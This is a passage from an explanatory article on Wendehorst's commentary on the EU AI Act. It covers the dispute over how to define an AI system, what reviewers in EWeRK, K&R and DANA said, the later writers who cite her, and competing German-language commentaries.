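- Systems that improve or speed up established methods of mathematical optimisation, such as a learned shortcut in a physics simulation.
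- Basic data processing, such as spreadsheets and database filters.
- Classical heuristics, such as a traditional chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by fixed rules.
- Simple predictions, such as a forecast that just takes the average of past prices.

The two approaches give the same result for most of the four programs above. A fixed-rate tax calculator is basic data processing, and the Commission uses a trained spam filter as an example of machine learning. The Bar Association had already taken a similar position in September 2024, when it counted language-model chatbots as AI systems but excluded simple sorting algorithms, spam filters with predefined rules, and robot vacuum cleaners that follow set instructions.

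Wendehorst's approach and the Commission's can give different results for the chess program. The program searches intensively during use and contains expert knowledge about good positions, so it scores well on two of her factors, but the Commission excludes it. The Data Protection Report finds it unclear how such exclusions fit with the logic-based approaches that the Commission includes.

The treatment of regression, a standard statistical method for predicting an outcome from several characteristics, matters more in practice. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, a critique by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, objects that the Commission excludes linear and logistic regression in one context although they fall within the definition elsewhere. Lenders have long used logistic regression for credit scoring, which the Act lists as high-risk. The exclusion concerns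 systems that improve mathematical optimisation, so it should not cover a lender's scoring model, but a lender has a strong incentive to read it broadly. Under the three factors, such a model would score high on data and at least medium on openness, since Groß gives automated credit rating as an example of a result that leaves room for discretion.

At the ELI webinar on 19 February 2025, Wendehorst and Nessler argued that the guidelines could lead to simple tools such as spelling and grammar checkers being misclassified as AI systems. The Commission's examples of logic-based AI include language processing that relies on grammatical knowledge, which could also describe an old-fashioned grammar checker. Tatjana Evas of the Commission replied in general terms that the Commission would continue to use feedback in its work and remained committed to refining the guidelines.

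The second edition of the commentary covers the guidelines, but it is unclear from the publisher's description whether Wendehorst accepts the Commission's exclusions or still prefers the three factors.

### Certainty, wording and scope

A test of degree makes it hard for a company to know in advance whether the Act applies, and a mistake can lead to a fine. Groß favours the three-factor approach but concedes that a legally secure boundary is still hard to draw, especially for software that combines fixed rules with learning components. But the Act's own wording provides no sharper boundary, and the Commission also insists on case-by-case assessment and declines to give an exhaustive list. With the three factors, a company at least knows which features of its software to examine and document. Without a clear threshold, however, the factors don't provide much more certainty than the guidelines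 do.

Article 3(1) also names none of these factors. The preamble offers support for two of them. It refers to learning from data and to encoded knowledge, which correspond to data and expertise, and to reasoning, which has much in common with search during use. Openness of the task has the weakest basis. The preamble says that the definition should separate AI from simpler traditional software, and an open task is one sign of that difference, but a court could well decide that this factor adds to the law.

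Wendehorst's view of the Commission's role would make this less of a problem. She writes in the SIAK article that the Commission has the greatest possible freedom in deciding what the term means. If so, it could have adopted the three factors. Authorities will probably follow the guidelines in practice, but her claim goes too far legally. The Court of Justice has the final say and could reject the Commission's exclusions as easily as the three factors.

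CMS doubts that the definition needs to be narrow. It considers a broad one justified because AI develops quickly and the Act's risk categories later filter out harmless systems. Spelling checkers support this argument, since Wendehorst herself gives spell-checking as an example of a function exempt from the duty to mark AI-generated content. A provider is therefore little affected if its checker counts as an AI system.

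The argument is less reassuring for software outside the definition, because the risk categories never apply to it. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* notes that some legal scholars want the Act to cover more systems whose rules were written by people. Wendehorst's 2020 warning about unjust rules hidden in code supports their view, because a programmer can write such a rule by hand, such as one that marks down asylum applicants from certain regions. The program would use no training data, search for nothing and leave no discretion, so it would score low on all three factors.

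## How have reviewers and German-language legal writers used the commentary?

Reviewers of the first edition were struck by how quickly it came out. Hans-Peter Schwintowski, writing in issue 6/2024 of EWeRK, a journal on energy and competition law, called the speed "rekordverdächtig" (probably a record). The book was published in September 2024, about three months after the EU adopted the Act on 13 June, though Schwintowski counted five months.

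Schwintowski's remark appears on a bookseller's page for the commentary, alongside extracts from reviews in K&R, a journal on communications law, and the data protection magazine DANA (2025). Booksellers pick favourable passages, so the extracts leave out any doubts the reviewers had.

The extract from K&R (issue 6/2025) is weak evidence even of what its reviewer liked. The reviewer calls the commentary "wegweisend" (pioneering) and says that a concise introduction by the editors gives quick access to a complex area of law. The sentence about the introduction appears word for word in the publisher's description of the first edition, Martini and Wendehorst (2024). The reviewer presumably copied it, perhaps without checking, since the first edition's table of contents lists no introduction.

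### What the DANA extract leaves out

The bookseller's extract from the DANA review joins two passages. In one, the reviewer, who signs as "hhs", calls the book's clear structure "voll gelungen" (a complete success), and in the other recommends the book as a good starting point for anyone who deals with the Act. The extract leaves out everything between these passages, which is most of the review and includes all of its criticism.

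The reviewer names three things the book is meant to offer: detailed scholarly explanations, practical advice and a clear structure. The phrase "voll gelungen" applies only to the structure. To test the practical advice, the reviewer looked up how the Act relates to the GDPR, a subject the publisher's advertising had promised to cover. The answer depended on which word one looked up in the index:

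- "Datenschutz" (data protection) leads to the notes on Article 2, where margin number 142 names two provisions that apply independently of the GDPR. These are Article 10(5), which lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, and Article 59, on the use of personal data in regulatory sandboxes.
- "Datenschutz-Grundverordnung" (the GDPR's full German name) leads to the notes on Article 8. Margin number 15 says there that the Act contains important exceptions to the GDPR, but it neither lists them nor refers to the notes on Article 2.
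- "DSGVO" (the German abbreviation) leads to the notes on Article 71, which deal only with the personal data of whoever registers a system in the EU database.

A developer who wanted to check a recruitment system for ethnic bias would need the first of these entries but could easily find the second instead. The reviewer says that a reference to unnamed exceptions is not much help in practice, but ends by praising the index. In describing the second edition of Martini and Wendehorst, the publisher promises explanations of overlaps with laws such as the GDPR "stellenweise" (in places), which sounds more cautious than the promise the reviewer had tested.

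The other main criticism concerns the right to complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. According to margin number 10 of the notes on that article, a person cannot force the authority to deal with the complaint. DANA's reviewer thinks this is probably wrong because Article 85 comes under the heading "Remedies", and a complaint that an authority could ignore would be a petition rather than a remedy. The reviewer also points to the Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, which required data protection authorities to deal with complaints under the GDPR.

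The reviewer's reading would entitle someone who complains about a credit scoring system to a decision, while the commentary's would let the authority simply add the complaint to its files. The commentary's reading is stronger than the reviewer suggests. Under Article 85, authorities take complaints into account in their market surveillance, and the Act has no counterpart to the GDPR rule that lets people sue an authority that fails to handle their complaint. But the heading counts against the commentary's reading, and the reviewer could fairly expect a fuller discussion.

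None of this criticism concerns notes that Wendehorst is known to have written. The review has nothing on how she reads the definition of an AI system or the bans in Article 5, and neither do the extracts from the other two. To find responses to her readings, one has to look at the footnotes of later writers.

### What later writers cite Wendehorst for

In *Ein Jahr KI-VO*, a 2025 article in the Austrian business law journal RdW, Alavi Kia and Maier-Herbeck, lawyers at Cerha Hempel, explain how companies can tell whether a system is high-risk. Ukrow cites Wendehorst in the opening pages of a free commentary on Article 3 published by a German media regulator. Ruttloff and colleagues cite her on Articles 3 and 4 in a 2026 paper on AI literacy.

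| Notes cited | Cited by | Cited for | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art. 3, no. 1 | Ukrow | Rewording definitions from other EU laws can make EU law less uniform | Support for a general remark |
| Art. 3, no. 2 | Ukrow | Many definitions changed during the negotiations | Plain statement |
| Art. 3, no. 7 | Ukrow | Whether the term "AI system" affects the scope of other product laws | Disputed |
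| Art. 3, no. 9 | Ukrow | Problems with the EU's machinery regulation | Further reading |
| Art. 3, no. 64 | Alavi Kia and Maier-Herbeck | "Provider" corresponds to "manufacturer" in other laws | Plain statement |
| Art. 3, no. 84 | Alavi Kia and Maier-Herbeck; Ruttloff and colleagues | Who counts as the deployer | Interpretation adopted |
| Art. 4 | Ruttloff and colleagues | The AI literacy duty is an appeal | Contested reading adopted |
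| Art. 6, nos. 93–94 | Alavi Kia and Maier-Herbeck | Criticism of the exceptions to high-risk status | Support for a criticism, probably credited to the wrong author |

Legal writers have used margin number 84 of the commentary to fill out the Act's definition of a deployer. In German, the Act defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system "in eigener Verantwortung", on their own responsibility. Alavi Kia and Maier-Herbeck, citing Wendehorst, explain this as use on one's own account and at one's own risk, which is more specific than the Act. Ruttloff and colleagues cite the same margin number for a compatible point, that a company is the deployer of the systems its employees operate. Neither paper treats this reading as controversial, but it would be harder to apply to an employee who uses a private chatbot account for work without telling anyone.

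The citation to the notes on Article 6 seems to name the wrong author. Alavi Kia and Maier-Herbeck report that legal writers consistently criticise the four exceptions that can take a listed use out of the high-risk category, such as the one for narrow procedural tasks like sorting incoming documents. Critics doubt that such specific exceptions will apply to many systems, and it is unclear where one ends and the next begins. The two lawyers credit margin numbers 93 and 94 to Wendehorst, but Ruschemeier says she wrote the notes on Article 6, so the criticism is probably hers. Such mistakes are easy to make when an editor's name is in the book's title, and they can make her seem more widely cited than she is.

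On difficult questions in their own subject, Alavi Kia and Maier-Herbeck mostly turn to other writers. For instance, they ask whether a provider can avoid the high-risk rules by restricting what its system is meant for, and what happens if a program for filtering job applications is also sold for managing documents. They answer that the provider can largely choose the purpose, and that one high-risk purpose makes the whole system high-risk ("Einmal Hochrisiko, alles Hochrisiko"). For these points they rely mainly on journal articles by Borges and by Ebers and Streitbörger.

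The two lawyers do draw on the commentary when they suggest an exception for deployers. They think a company that used such a program only to manage documents might escape the deployer's duties under Article 26, because the danger that makes the program high-risk could not arise from that use. They add that product safety law doesn't normally impose duties on users at all, and cite Eisenberger's notes on Article 26 for this point. Eisenberger is simply stating the law there, and the two lawyers draw the conclusion about deployers themselves.

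They also do not cite Wendehorst on two points where one might expect it. They quote the Act's definition of an AI system and refer readers to the Commission's guidelines, without mentioning her three-factor approach. Like her, they describe the Act as product safety law, but they cite Borges and a 2021 article by Roos and Weitz for this. That article discussed the Commission's draft, so the description was in use three years before the commentary came out. Later writers who use it did not necessarily take it from Wendehorst.

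### Ukrow's disagreement

Ukrow argues that the AI Act's definition of an AI system does not determine the scope of the EU's older product laws, such as those on cars, aircraft and machines, or of the more detailed rules that the Commission makes under them. In a footnote of a few words, he openly disagrees with Wendehorst, attributing the opposite view, at least in outline ("im Ansatz"), to her margin number 7.

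He is right about the product laws themselves. A car falls under vehicle law whether or not it contains AI, and Article 3 of the AI Act defines its terms only "for the purposes of this Regulation". His position is weaker for the more detailed rules that the Commission makes under those laws. The AI Act amended several product laws, including those on vehicles and civil aviation, so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules about AI systems as the Act defines them. The Commission therefore has to use the Act's definition to know when that obligation applies.

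The question matters more in practice now that the Commission has to add AI requirements to the machinery regulation, because manufacturers will want to know which control software those requirements cover. Wendehorst had already discussed problems with that regulation at margin number 9, and Ukrow simply refers his readers to her discussion of them.

Ukrow's bibliography also lists Wendehorst's MMR article on the three factors and a 2021 study on biometric recognition that she and Yannic Duller wrote for the European Parliament. Her influence on other writers therefore doesn't depend on the commentary alone, and it would be hard to separate the effects of her publications.

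These examples all come from freely available texts. Much German and Austrian legal writing is in paid databases, including most of the rival commentaries, whose authors have the most reason to argue with Wendehorst over particular words. The share of plain statements among citations to her could be quite different there. It is also unclear whether any court or ministry has relied on the book. Judgments on the high-risk rules are unlikely for some time, because those rules do not apply yet.

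### The rivals and the claim to be first

DANA's reviewer calls the book the first commentary on the market. Whether that is true depends partly on what counts as a commentary. The same issue of the magazine reviews *KI-VO Leitfaden für die Praxis*, a practical guide edited by Schwartmann, Keber and Zenner, and gives its publication date as 1 August 2024, seven weeks before Martini and Wendehorst's. But the guide is arranged by subject and is about a quarter as long, so it doesn't refute the reviewer's claim.

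Feiler and Forgó's *KI-VO* is a more serious challenge to the claim that Martini and Wendehorst's book was the first full commentary on the Act. Alavi Kia and Maier-Herbeck date *KI-VO* to 2024 and cite it by article and margin number, as one cites a commentary. Without the month, it is impossible to say which book came first, though Martini and Wendehorst's was certainly among the first.

| Work | Published | Length | Editors or author |
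|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartmann, Keber and Zenner (guide) | August 2024 | 325 pages | Three editors, 23 authors |
| Martini and Wendehorst, first edition | September 2024 | 1,178 pages | Two law professors, 16 authors including them |
| Feiler and Forgó | 2024 | not established | Two authors |
| Ukrow | September 2025 | about 217 pages on Article 3 alone | One author, for a media regulator |
| Andrae and Pohle | 2026 | 1,440 pages | An AI regulation specialist and a practising lawyer, 23 authors including them |

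Bomhard, Pieper and Wende, and also Zankl, have competing commentaries as well.

The closest competitor in size is Andrae and Pohle's *KI-VO* (2026). It costs €220, slightly more than the second edition of Martini and Wendehorst at €209. Its publisher advertises a legal, technical and ethical perspective. Only two of its 23 contributors are listed as professors, so it probably leans more towards legal and business practice than Martini and Wendehorst, whose editors are both professors.

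Ukrow's competing commentary is free and gives Article 3 more than twice as many pages as Wendehorst's notes did in the first edition. Some of the extra pages contain tables that show the negotiating positions of the Commission, the Council and the Parliament side by side, so readers can check the drafts to see how a definition came about.

A book's early publication also affects how often other writers cite it. When Alavi Kia and Maier-Herbeck looked back on the Act's first year in September 2025, they cited three books on it, all from 2024: Martini and Wendehorst, Feiler and Forgó, and the guide by Schwartmann, Keber and Zenner. Some of Wendehorst's early citations may be due as much to the small number of alternatives as to her arguments. Authors now have more commentaries to choose from, including Andrae and Pohle.
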